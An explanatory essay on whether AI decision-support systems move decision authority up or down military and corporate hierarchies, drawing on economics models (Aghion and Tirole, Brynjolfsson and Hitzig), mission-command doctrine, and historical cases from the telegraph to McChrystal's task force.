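# Does AI decision support centralize control in organizations?

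## What it means to centralize a decision

Centralization means moving decisions to a higher level of an organization, such as from a shop to its head office or from a brigade to the headquarters above it. Delegation is the opposite, in which a superior gives a subordinate the right to decide a class of cases, such as every purchase under a certain sum. Armies and companies have long argued over how much to centralize and how much to delegate, and they are arguing again now that software can advise everyone in the hierarchy at once.

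An AI decision support system is software that gathers data, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. In a company, it might forecast sales and draft a purchase order. In an army, it might propose targets, suggest a course of action or calculate the collateral damage (the harm to civilians and their property) that an attack would probably cause, according to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, a study of the law of targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

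Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that such tools assist human decisions without influencing them. If they are right, knowing who formally approved a decision doesn't reliably show who made it.

### Five steps of one decision

"Deciding" covers several jobs, and different people can hold them. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, counted four: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argued that large organizations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a decision are not the people who ratify and monitor it. Decision support software does most of its work before anyone ratifies anything, so a slightly different division, into five steps, suits it better:

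1. Setting the rule: fixing thresholds, data and procedures in advance for many cases. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends for instance that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support at all.
2. Gathering information about the case at hand.
3. Proposing options, which includes leaving some out.
4. Approving one of them.
5. Stopping or overriding the decision once it is under way.

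Two invented cases show how different levels of an organization can handle different steps of a decision. The first is a military strike involving a brigade, the division above it, and the theater headquarters that runs the campaign. It is loosely modeled on the process that U.S. Africa Command describes for its planned strikes, in which staff identify and nominate a target, military lawyers review the nomination, and several levels of command oversee the whole process. The second is a shop in a retail chain that reorders stock under a regional manager and a head office. "Up" and "down" mark steps that move to a higher or lower level when the organization adopts the software.

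| Step | Strike, before | Strike, after | Stock order, before | Stock order, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Theater headquarters writes the target criteria | Theater headquarters, which now also sets the score a target needs to appear on a list | Head office sets the budget and the suppliers | Head office, which now also sets a stock level for each product |
| Gathering information | Division analysts, watching drone video | Theater headquarters' data system (up) | Shop manager, counting shelves | Head office's database, fed by the tills (up) |
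| Proposing options | Division targeting staff | Brigade intelligence officer, working from the ranked list (down) | Shop manager | Head office's software (up) |
| Approving | Division commander | Theater commander (up) | Regional manager | Shop manager (down) |
| Stopping or overriding | Division commander | Theater commander (up) | Regional manager | Shop manager, by changing quantities (down) |

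In the strike case, software does the sifting that used to need a room of division analysts, so a brigade officer can nominate a target alone. The theater commander now sees the same file as the division commander and takes over the approval. In the shop case, drafting moves up and approval moves down. Head office's software writes the order, and because the draft is already within budget, the regional manager stops signing it and the shop makes the final decision.

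Did the software centralize the shop? Someone who looks at approvals will answer no, and someone who looks at proposals will answer yes.

Real organizations also move single steps of a decision on purpose. The U.S. Army is piloting a data operations center, and its director, Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, said in the Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* that the center will relieve divisions of data management problems. This centralizes part of the information step, but a division commander could still keep all of their authority to decide.

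### Formal and real authority

The shop manager in the example has the right to change any line of the order. But if the draft has 400 lines, arrives at closing time and is usually sensible, the manager will tap "confirm".

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In their account, a superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the case risks replacing a decent proposal with a worse one. If the two want roughly similar things, the superior therefore approves the subordinate's proposal. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

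Their model makes this exact. A superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. Learning costs both of them effort. An informed superior picks the option she likes best, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, his favorite goes through; it is worth b to him, and on average αB to her, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how well his preferences serve hers. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of effort, the superior can expect

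E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB

and the subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − E)·e.

In a hypothetical case where E is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the subordinate's choice prevails 64 percent of the time and the superior's 20 percent. If a dashboard then raises E to 0.7 and the subordinate works as hard as before, the subordinate's share falls to 24 percent and the superior's rises to 70 percent. Control has moved up without any change to the organization chart or job descriptions.

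But the subordinate will probably work less hard. Extra effort benefits him only when the superior is uninformed, so its value to him is (1 − E)·b, which the dashboard has cut from 0.8b to 0.3b. If e drops to 0.5, his share shrinks to 15 percent, and in another 15 percent of cases nobody knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole treat this loss of initiative as the main drawback of a well-informed superior, and as a reason for the superior to give the subordinate the formal right to decide, because a subordinate whom no one can overrule has more reason to gather information.

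In the same model, the superior's return on her own effort is (1 − αe)·B, which falls as the subordinate becomes better informed. Software that makes learning easier for him therefore gives her less reason to investigate. Decision support usually makes learning easier for both, and much of the disagreement about AI and centralization is over whose learning it eases more, which determines which effect is larger.

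Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency as other conditions that move real authority down to subordinates while formal authority stays where it is. AI could worsen both. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, cite public reports that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. If the number of recommendations grows by anything like the same factor and the approving general has no more time to review them, the general will approve more of them on trust.

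Control can move sideways as well as up and down. Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, distinguishes vertical decentralization, which delegates power down the line of managers, from horizontal decentralization, in which non-managers share power. The analysts who maintain a forecasting model are a good example of such non-managers, as are the outside vendors who built it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the menu of options can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision.

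### Mission command and detailed orders

The U.S. Army's doctrine for delegating decisions is called mission command. Its command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines this as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation." The superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve the purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* describes the same division, in which seniors assign missions, explain the intent behind them, and leave subordinates as free as possible to decide how to accomplish them.

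The opposite of mission command is detailed command, the other basic concept of command in an earlier manual, the U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012). A detailed order tells a company to leave at five, take the north road, halt at the bridge and fire on a signal. A mission order tells it to keep the enemy from crossing the river before noon, so that the division can withdraw. If the bridge is down, only the company with the detailed order has to ask for new instructions.

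Mission command goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and the case for it was always about information. The reformers saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory" because a commander who interferes takes over other people's work and ends up with more tasks than one person can do. American field regulations of 1905 told officers to avoid detailed instructions where orders would take a long time to arrive, or where the sender could not foresee the circumstances. Both conditions depend on technology. They are less common for a headquarters with live video and instant communications than for one that relies on couriers, which is why AI is in tension with mission command.

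Mission command has always let commanders keep some decisions for themselves. Under the U.S. Army's manual, commanders should fit the level of control to the operation, weighing factors such as risk, training, trust, rules of engagement and legal or ethical ambiguity. An air assault needs tight control because many units must act in step, while a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. An army can therefore let a captain choose the route but reserve target engagement authority, the right to approve a given strike, for a general.

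Under the same manual, commanders who delegate authority to make a decision remain accountable for what their subordinates do with it. An observer who knows whom a court-martial or a board would blame therefore still knows little about who made the decision.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct measure of centralization is the level at which a decision is approved. In April 2016 Colonel Steve Warren, spokesman for the coalition fighting Islamic State, described a change in who could accept the risk of civilian casualties in a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that this authority passed from the head of U.S. Central Command to the commander of the task force running the campaign or his deputy. The level of approval depended on how many civilians the planners believed to be at risk, and the most dangerous strikes might still go to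 Central Command, Warren said in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016).

A change in approval level shows that authority moved, but not that software moved it. Approval levels also change for political reasons. Under the Biden administration, deliberate strikes were vetted through the Joint Staff in Washington and the executive branch, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. President Trump then loosened the rules. A study that attributes a shift to AI has to rule out political explanations like this one.

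Companies set spending limits, the amounts that managers at each level can commit without further approval. Raising the limit for shop managers delegates decisions to them, at least on paper. But it gives them less control if the ordering software rejects any quantity outside a range set by head office.

An override rate can measure how often a superior reverses a subordinate or how often a user departs from a system's recommendation. The two are easy to confuse, and a low rate is hard to interpret in either case. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may act without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards, though doing so takes some trouble. A sensible superior then tolerates any disagreement too minor to justify that trouble. An override rate of two percent could mean that headquarters has given up control, or that it firmly controls the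 two percent of cases it cares about. The rate should therefore be reported with some description of the cases that were overridden.

The frequency of intervention, meaning how often a superior gives orders on a matter that belongs to a subordinate, reflects daily practice more closely than any written rule. It has to be measured relative to the number of operations, because ten interventions in a month of twenty operations indicate much more centralized control than ten in a month of two thousand.

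A leader does not centralize a decision merely by seeing more. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, separate four things a commander needs: authority, communication, situational awareness (knowing what is happening) and situational understanding (knowing why, and what to do about it). A live video feed in a general's office adds to awareness. Matei and Reed warn that such visibility can tempt senior officers to micromanage tactical decisions, and in 1996 the U.S. Marine Corps similarly described information that leads to "overcontrol" as worse than useless. These predictions are plausible, but confirming them requires finding cases where senior officers intervened.

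These measures all miss one case. A captain who knows that the general is watching through a feed may choose what the general would have chosen, without the two communicating. Real authority has then moved up to the general, but approval forms, spending limits and override logs will not show it. Interviews might, as might comparing what captains do when the feed works with what they do when it fails.

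### The competing views

On one view, superiors delegate decisions mainly because they lack the knowledge to make them, so better information will lead them to take those decisions back.

On the opposite view, it pushes decisions downward, because a well-informed and well-advised subordinate is someone a superior can afford to trust.

Hill and Niemi share the view that whether technology centralizes or decentralizes control depends on the consequences of a mistake, the time available, trust and politics.

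Some argue that the software matters more than the level of the hierarchy at which decisions are made, because control passes to whoever builds and configures the software. On this view, many decisions may go wrong at once.

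## The case that better information pulls decisions upward

Suppose a captain orders a strike on the wrong house and civilians die. If the general had no way of knowing about the strike, most people will accept that as an excuse. If live video of the house was running in the general's office, the general no longer has that excuse. Army doctrine holds the general accountable in both cases, but the video lets people ask why nobody at headquarters stopped the strike. A cautious general will start watching such strikes and will soon start deciding whether they go ahead.

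Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, describes a four-star general who was proud of having directed a strike himself. He watched drone footage of a compound for two hours, saw two insurgent leaders go in and armed men come and go, and concluded that any civilians inside must know what the place was for. He then ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. He thought that since he would have to answer for the strike if it went wrong, he should make sure it went the way he wanted.

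Singer adds that nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander. Armies have lost battles because subordinates misread their orders, and a general who follows the fighting can change the plan without first explaining the change to anyone. This reason is weaker than the one about blame, because a general who can state a purpose clearly can leave subordinates to carry it out, which is how mission command works.

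### Coordination and prediction

Blame explains why leaders want to decide, but the organization sometimes clearly benefits when they do. If two companies on opposite sides of a hill call for the same artillery battery, neither can judge which of them needs it more, so the decision is better made by a headquarters that sees both.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens the standard objection to centralization. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the knowledge they needed, because most of it was local and hard to put into words. In their view, AI turns local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and lets headquarters process far more of that data.

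Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each manager puts effort into learning the business, and whoever owns the ovens and premises controls how they are used. A number λ (at least 1) measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. A number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is then more efficient whenever

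λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, central ownership is better once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent. If α is 0, any gain from coordination is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold.

All this assumes that the manager's knowledge can reach headquarters. If only she knows what the neighborhood likes to eat and she can't pass it on, headquarters gains nothing by owning her ovens, and she should own them because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning. Once sales data and forecasts give headquarters the same knowledge, the case for leaving the decision with her is much weaker. Mrs. Fields Cookies built an early system of this kind in the 1980s, which gave shops instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed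 the decision-making process from the store level."

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can process the affairs of only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs a λ of about 6, which few businesses could hope for. A headquarters that can handle all 100 needs a λ of only about 1.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to keep raising K, so they expect larger firms with less autonomy for local managers.

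Whether AI centralizes control depends on which way knowledge flows. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, sits at headquarters, and that AI could bring it to the shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but think central control still prevails where the units depend heavily on one another.

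### A prediction from 1958

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made a similar forecast in "Management in the 1980's" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1958). *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) sets out the reasoning they shared with later writers. On this view, middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations. Computers would carry it instead, so top managers could bypass middle managers and take over their decisions. Most of the remaining middle managers would move down into routine work and a few would move up, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass.

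Leavitt checked on the forecast himself in about 1966. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, found that information was being centralized but that "centralization of decisions is not so apparent". Some companies used their central data to make decisions centrally. In others, people at every level used the data and made as many decisions as before, or more. Middle managers were still there, though Klahr and Leavitt pointed out that 1986 was still 20 years away.

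The evidence had become contradictory by the time Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed it. Interviews at 19 insurance companies linked computers to fewer layers of management and more centralized decisions. A study of 254 city, county and state governments linked computers to more layers and, apparently, more delegation. Among 110 New Jersey manufacturers, computers in the plants were associated with decentralization, and computers at head office with centralization.

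Pinsonneault and Kraemer argued that managers use computers to get what they already wanted. Where top managers controlled both the computing and the organization's main decisions, they used the technology to cut middle managers. Where control was dispersed, middle managers used it to increase their own numbers. This explanation fits the findings well, although a count of middle managers is only a rough guide to who decides what.

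Later research on large companies gives the forecast more support. *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (Klein, 2013) quotes research by Julie Wulf suggesting that removing layers of management moved some decisions up rather than down, from division managers to functional managers at the top, such as heads of finance or marketing. Chief executives also became more involved in internal operations. Research by Maria Guadalupe, Hongyi Li and Wulf, published by the business school INSEAD, links the growing number of these functional managers to investment in information technology, but also to companies narrowing their range of businesses, so technology doesn't explain all of the growth. Leavitt and Whisler seem to have been right that decisions would move upward in some large firms, but wrong to expect this everywhere.

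### Telegraph, radio and the *Mayaguez*

Armies had faced the problem a century earlier. On April 26, 1855, during the Crimean War, Prime Minister Palmerston told the House of Commons that the telegraph to Balaklava was open, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. A 300-mile undersea cable now gave British and French commanders almost instant contact with their governments, as Peterson describes in *The Queen's Messenger*. As a result, General Pélissier, who commanded the French army, had to listen to military advice from Napoleon III, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. The emperor could now reach his commander in the field, but he could see no more of the battlefield than before.

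Radio gave Hitler the same reach in the Second World War. Singer writes that he sent detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front, bypassing the army's command staff. But the German army had first taken up radio between the wars to share information and coordinate quickly, under a doctrine that pushed decisions down to junior leaders, according to Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*. The American general George Marshall also had radio and teletype, but he kept to setting broad goals. Whether leaders used radio to interfere depended on the leader.

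In 1975 American forces tried to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a cargo ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The commander on the scene received so much advice and so many orders from Washington that he eventually "just turned the radios off". Singer takes this story from a single book, Chris Hables Gray's *Postmodern War*. If it is accurate, the commander could shut out Washington in a way that later officers may not be able to. An officer whose maps, drone video and target lists arrive over the same network as the general's orders can't cut off the orders without losing the rest.

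### The tactical general

Singer called a senior officer who makes a junior officer's decisions a "tactical general". He meant it as the reverse of the "strategic corporal", Marine general Charles Krulak's phrase for junior troops whose actions can now affect a whole war. Singer thought experience with drones and other unmanned systems was showing that military networks gave junior officers less initiative, where enthusiasts had expected more.

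Besides accountability and intent, he offers a less flattering cause, which he calls the "Super Bowl" effect. Generals have prepared for battle all their lives and often remember field command as the best part of their careers, so they don't want to miss the fighting. If this is right, a live feed should draw them into raids and air strikes much more than into fuel deliveries.

While the four-star general was choosing a bomb, he was doing a job that normally belongs to junior officers, who could not do his job in the meantime. Simonetti and Tripodi similarly fear that networks will turn the commander from a coach into a chess player who moves the pieces directly, bypassing the levels of command in between.

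Singer's most serious worry is about the next generation of officers. A former commander of a drone squadron told him that a lieutenant who learns to think "the guys in the back are smarter" will one day be a colonel or a general, with decisions to make and no experience of making them. The complaint dates back at least to the telegraph. According to TheArticle, Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of people who had once acted for themselves and were now "content to be at the end of the wire". This lack of practice would also reinforce centralization, because juniors who never decide become worse at deciding, which gives their superiors a better reason to take over.

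But the squadron commander was making a prediction, and Singer has no evidence that officers who grew up under drone video decide worse than their predecessors. The rest of his case relies heavily on interviews, many of them anonymous, with officers who remembered being overruled or pestered. Captains whom generals watched but left alone had no interference to report, so the interviews show that tactical generals exist but not how common they are.

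### The same worry about AI

An AI system could centralize an army's decisions even if no general intervenes in them. Lipsky (2025), an Army captain who teaches at West Point, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* that if commanders at every level consult the same model, the army would be centralizing "not at the top, but within an imperfect model". It would risk giving every officer who hands over the analysis of a battle "the exact same coach, if not the exact same commander". This would defeat one purpose of mission command, which is to draw on the ingenuity of subordinates.

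Nobody above the lieutenant decides anything here, so this isn't centralization in the usual sense unless headquarters chooses the model, its data and its settings. Lipsky also argues that such models invent facts and present them confidently, and that people defer to them anyway. The point about centralization doesn't depend on the models being unreliable, because a more reliable model would give a lieutenant better grounds for deferring to it, and the army's decisions would then depend on it even more.

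Lipsky wants to confine AI to frequent, simple tasks such as forecasting fuel needs, and to have officers learn to plan without it before they use it. He also suggests giving them deliberately faulty models in exercises and grading them on whether they notice when the model's description of the battlefield doesn't match the one in front of them.

Salinas and Gioe raise a related worry about bold decisions in *The End of Audacity?* (Modern War Institute, December 2025). They suggest that decision software would have advised against the Athenian charge at Marathon, a Union regiment's bayonet charge at Gettysburg and Eisenhower's decision to launch D-Day in a short break in the weather. This is guesswork, since nobody has tested such a system on these battles with the information available at the time. They also concede that many bold decisions have failed, and that better information can sometimes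 give a commander the confidence to take a risk.

Salinas and Gioe's more useful point is about failed attacks. If the software put the odds of success at 20 percent and the commander attacked anyway, an inquiry can use that number against the commander. Other commanders will notice, and they may start following the software's recommendations even when they believe those are wrong, without any superior intervening. Salinas and Gioe don't claim that this moves decisions to headquarters. But they note that an army's priorities shape its software, and that an army that prizes protecting its troops will build a more cautious system than one that rewards initiative. Whoever sets that level of caution would then influence many attacks without ordering or forbidding any of them.

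### Where the argument is weakest

A general who spends two hours on each strike can decide on five in a ten-hour day, with no time for anything else. Any other decisions have to wait or go to someone else. An Air Force officer told Singer about information that could have saved lives but "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". On D-Day, Salinas and Gioe write, German panzer divisions could not move without Hitler's approval, and he was asleep until hours after the landings had begun.

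Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would answer that AI removes this limit by raising K, the number of units headquarters can process. But K measures the capacity of headquarters as a whole, including its software. The general can't review any more cases than before, and so will approve most of the extra ones on trust. The argument that leaders take decisions back because they can now see the case therefore applies only to the few cases they have time to look at.

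Even then, they may not understand what they see. Singer writes that in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. AI might well have caught that mistake by checking the figures in the video against the known positions of American units. It helps less with things no sensor has recorded, such as details that Lipsky's sergeant can see on the ground but the model has filled in wrongly.

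Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot keep an advantage in rare situations with little data and turbulent periods when quick reactions to local information matter. They expect the advantage to shrink as AI improves. It will probably shrink more slowly in war than in retail, because an enemy benefits from creating situations that the other side's data doesn't cover. The case for central control is therefore strongest for decisions that recur often and leave good records, like baking cookies or resupplying fuel. If Singer is right about the Super Bowl effect, those are the decisions that generals least want to take over.

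## The case that better information pushes decisions downward

Baking times and fuel deliveries recur, so headquarters can learn them from records. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) was more interested in decisions that depend on passing circumstances. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of cargo steamers and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities. Hayek argued that society benefits from such knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision or takes an active part in it.

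Hayek gave two reasons why a central authority can't simply collect local knowledge. The authority would work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those may be the differences that matter. The knowledge also has to be used promptly, because by the time headquarters learns that a ship has an empty hold, the ship may have sailed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns local know-how into data. This answers the first reason, the loss of local detail in averages, better than the second, the need to decide in time. A model can take in a photograph of every ship's hold without averaging them, but headquarters gains nothing from a photograph unless its order comes back before the ship leaves.

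Hayek thought the "man on the spot" also needs some outside information, because he has to fit his decisions in with everyone else's. In a market, he gets it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, without an order from anyone and mostly without knowing the cause. For Hayek, the choice between central and local planning depended on whether it was easier to give a central authority all the scattered knowledge or to give individuals the little extra they need.

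This is a strong argument for delegation in an army. A captain may need only a few facts from headquarters, while headquarters would need thousands from the captain. But Hayek was writing about whole economies, and an army has no prices, so the captain needs another way to learn what the other units are doing and what the general wants most.

### A shared picture instead of orders

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the U.S. Joint Staff, suggested giving every unit a live picture of the battlefield. Their 1998 article "Network-Centric Warfare: Its Origin and Future" brought this idea, known as network-centric warfare, to wide attention. Cebrowski said in Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) that large, complex military operations work best when organized from the bottom up, but that commanders tend to synchronize them from the top.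 With a network, units could "self-synchronize", or coordinate with one another to achieve the commander's purpose.

Garstka sets out the steps of this argument in AFCEA's *Network-Centric Warfare Offers Warfighting Advantage*, following a 2001 Defense Department report to Congress. Linked forces share more information. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a similar understanding of the situation. That understanding speeds up command and lets units collaborate and self-synchronize, so the force fights more effectively.

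Suppose an army company finds a bridge down and turns south. The neighboring company sees the turn on its own screen, notices that it leaves a road unguarded, and moves to cover the road. Without that shared information, brigade headquarters would have had to hear from the first company, spot the gap, and order the second to fill it.

Garstka's best evidence is about the first and last steps. In the mid-1990s, U.S. Air Force pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock combat, some in F-15C fighters with datalinks that shared the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft, and others in F-15Cs with only voice radio. The average kill ratio was more than 150 percent higher with datalinks. The trial shows that shared information made pilots better at fighting. But fighter pilots already make most of their own decisions once a fight starts, so the trial doesn't show whether such information moves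 decisions down to people who didn't make them before.

Garstka also describes an Army exercise, in more detail about who made the decisions. A radar aircraft and a drone found an armored column approaching at night, about ten miles from a brigade's positions. The brigade commander consulted the division commander and decided to attack it from the air. An airborne controller then chose to use F-16s in pairs and sent them targets over a datalink. The first wave put two battalions out of action. The people in the air chose how to attack, but the decision to attack involved two levels of command above them.

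### *Power to the Edge*

*Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003) developed the theory into a plan for reorganizing the U.S. military. The "edge" is the part of an organization that acts on the world around it, such as a rifle platoon or a shop assistant. Alberts and Hayes set four conditions for self-synchronization: a clear and consistent understanding of what the commander wants, good shared information, competence at every level, and trust in the information, the equipment and one another. They did not recommend self-synchronization where these conditions are missing.

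Senior commanders would still state the purpose, allocate resources and set the rules of engagement, but the fighting forces would apply those rules themselves. Of the five steps of a decision, rule-setting would stay at the top, while proposing and approving would move down.

The main historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson planned to sail straight at the French and Spanish line, so that the battle would break up into fights between individual ships, where his crews' better seamanship and faster gunnery would give them an advantage. He discussed the plan with his captains in several meetings on his flagship. Once the battle began, the captains could barely communicate, yet they repeatedly came to one another's aid against larger ships. Nelson was killed, but the British lost no ships and their enemies lost about 20.

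Trafalgar is odd evidence for networks because the captains fought without one. They had talked through a plan together in advance and could see some of the battle. The example supports Alberts and Hayes on intent, competence and trust, and it suggests that an army with all three could delegate a good deal even with poor communications.

Alberts and Hayes also cite an experiment by Homa Bahrami and Harold Leavitt, who co-wrote the 1958 forecast about middle managers. Groups solved a puzzle for which each member held one piece of information. Some groups communicated through a hierarchy and others around a circle. Groups in the hierarchy were faster, but those in the circle learned faster and had better morale, and different members took the lead at different times. Alberts and Hayes concluded that a network connecting everyone to everyone could be both quick and adaptable, but this is a guess,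 since the experiment compared only the hierarchy and the circle.

### McChrystal's task force

The best-known account of these ideas in practice is *Team of Teams* (2015) by General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American special operations task force fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq. He describes two changes that he considered inseparable. He shared information very widely, including through a daily video conference that thousands of people could join, and he delegated approval. Subordinates used to wake him at night to approve strikes, but he realized that he seldom knew anything about the target that they didn't. He let them decide more for themselves while he continued to watch.

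By McChrystal's count, the task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to about 300 a month, or ten a night, two years later. A general who spent half an hour approving each raid would need five hours every night, so he would have to delegate most approvals or give them little thought. The raid numbers can't show which happened, so the main evidence is McChrystal's own account.

It is also unclear how much of the increase in raids came from delegation, because the task force gained drones, analysts and experience over those two years. More raids did not necessarily mean more success, since violence in Iraq was still rising in 2006.

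McChrystal's case still counts against the claim that leaders with more information will always make more of the decisions themselves. He had far more information than most generals before him, and he says this made him more willing to delegate decisions, because he could check that his subordinates understood the situation as he did.

### A staff for every captain

A general has a staff to collect reports, compare options and draft orders, while a captain has only a few people, who may be under fire. AI could narrow this gap, and a general might then trust captains with decisions that used to need a larger headquarters.

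In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander studies data from small drones, satellites and terrain models, chooses ground that will protect the flank and sends a platoon to hold it. Algorithms suggest where the platoon might engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give their own orders. Jensen and Kwon also expect soldiers to state their intent to machines. A soldier would give a swarm of drones an objective, a purpose and some limits, and might get back an estimate of the chance of success.

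This works only if the soldier and the algorithm interpret the instruction the same way. Officers learn to understand one another partly by studying the same battles and playing the same tactical games. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record the decisions people make in this training so that algorithms can learn from them too. Their proposal is therefore mainly about education, and their company of 2028 illustrates what it might achieve.

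Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer have proposed changing headquarters as well. In their "Adaptive Staff", as Matei and Reed describe it, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) work with human facilitators to draft plans and adjust them as new data arrives. Matei and Reed think agents could reduce the number of support staff, which would also make headquarters harder to find and attack. A small staff has less time to interfere with its subordinates, but if agents do the work of the officers they replace, a headquarters of 20 people could still write detailed orders for every company.

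Matei and Reed propose software that would tailor what each level sees. It would first "condense" video, reports and sensor readings from the field into databases that link people, places and events. It would then "distill" these into short messages for the units that need them. A battalion commander might get one message that the main supply route is blocked, with a recommended alternative, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges. They cite research that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

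Under this design, small units see only what helps them act quickly within the commander's intent, while higher headquarters can see everything. Alberts and Hayes wanted nearly the opposite, with people posting what they knew on the network and users searching for what they needed, so that nobody had to guess in advance what would be useful to whom.

Both designs have drawbacks. A battalion commander who has to search through 40 reports may decide too late. A commander who gets only the summary can reject the recommended route, but may never learn that one report mentioned a shallow crossing nearby. Whoever configures the filter therefore takes over some of the commander's real authority, even though the commander still formally makes the decision.

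Matei and Reed suggest tracking how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a sign of trust. But a high adoption rate, like a low override rate, could also mean that commanders have stopped checking them.

### The superior sees the picture too

The obvious objection is that shared information helps the general as much as the captain. Alberts and Hayes concede that a good network would make it possible to "centralize C2 [command and control] almost completely," so whether to centralize would depend on other factors.

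Some of the history they cite supports the objection. They write that commanders have very rarely given subordinates near-total freedom since the telegraph and radio made it possible to stay in touch. Israeli forces regarded the German army of the Second World War, which gave its commanders such freedom, as the most successful model in history. The Israelis still chose a system that lets headquarters step in, because they feared losing control of important engagements.

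Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why a general who can investigate a case might still leave the decision to a captain. The general's return on investigating is (1 − αe)·B, where e is the chance that the captain is well informed and α is how well the captain's preferences serve the general's. If α is 0.6 and e is 0.5, the return is 0.7B. If training and a shared purpose raise α to 0.9 and better information raises e to 0.9, the return falls to 0.19B, about a quarter as much. The four conditions for self-synchronization are largely ways of raising α and e. But the network also makes investigating easier, and where a mistake would do serious harm, even 0.19B may justify the effort.

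Software that speeds up communication can weaken one argument for delegation, that a general in a fast war has no time to step in. In a hypothetical case, an enemy truck stops for ten minutes. The captain's report takes three minutes to reach the general and waits six minutes for attention, and the order takes three minutes to come back. The truck has left by then, so the captain should have decided. If software cuts the report and the order to half a minute each, the whole process takes seven minutes and the general can decide.

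Faster communication by itself therefore favors the general, but a large number of cases favors the captain, because six trucks at once would lengthen the wait. Matei and Reed cite a simulation at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. An army could use the 3.3 minutes saved to let the captain fire sooner or to have a colonel look at the target first.

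Jamming is a stronger reply, since a general without a link can't intervene. But jamming also cuts the captain off from the shared picture. Matei and Reed point out that short, distilled messages need less bandwidth than raw data, so they may get through where video can't. The general's orders are short too, so they might also get through on the same weak link.

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general, plans for units to lose contact with headquarters. He wants commanders to train "command algorithms" in thousands of simulations and give them to subordinate units at the start of a war. In his example, a task force defending Taiwan is cut off from its headquarters, and hidden command posts keep directing fire with the algorithms' help. If two posts both think they are in charge, a missile unit's algorithm rejects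 their conflicting requests, which alerts them to the mistake.

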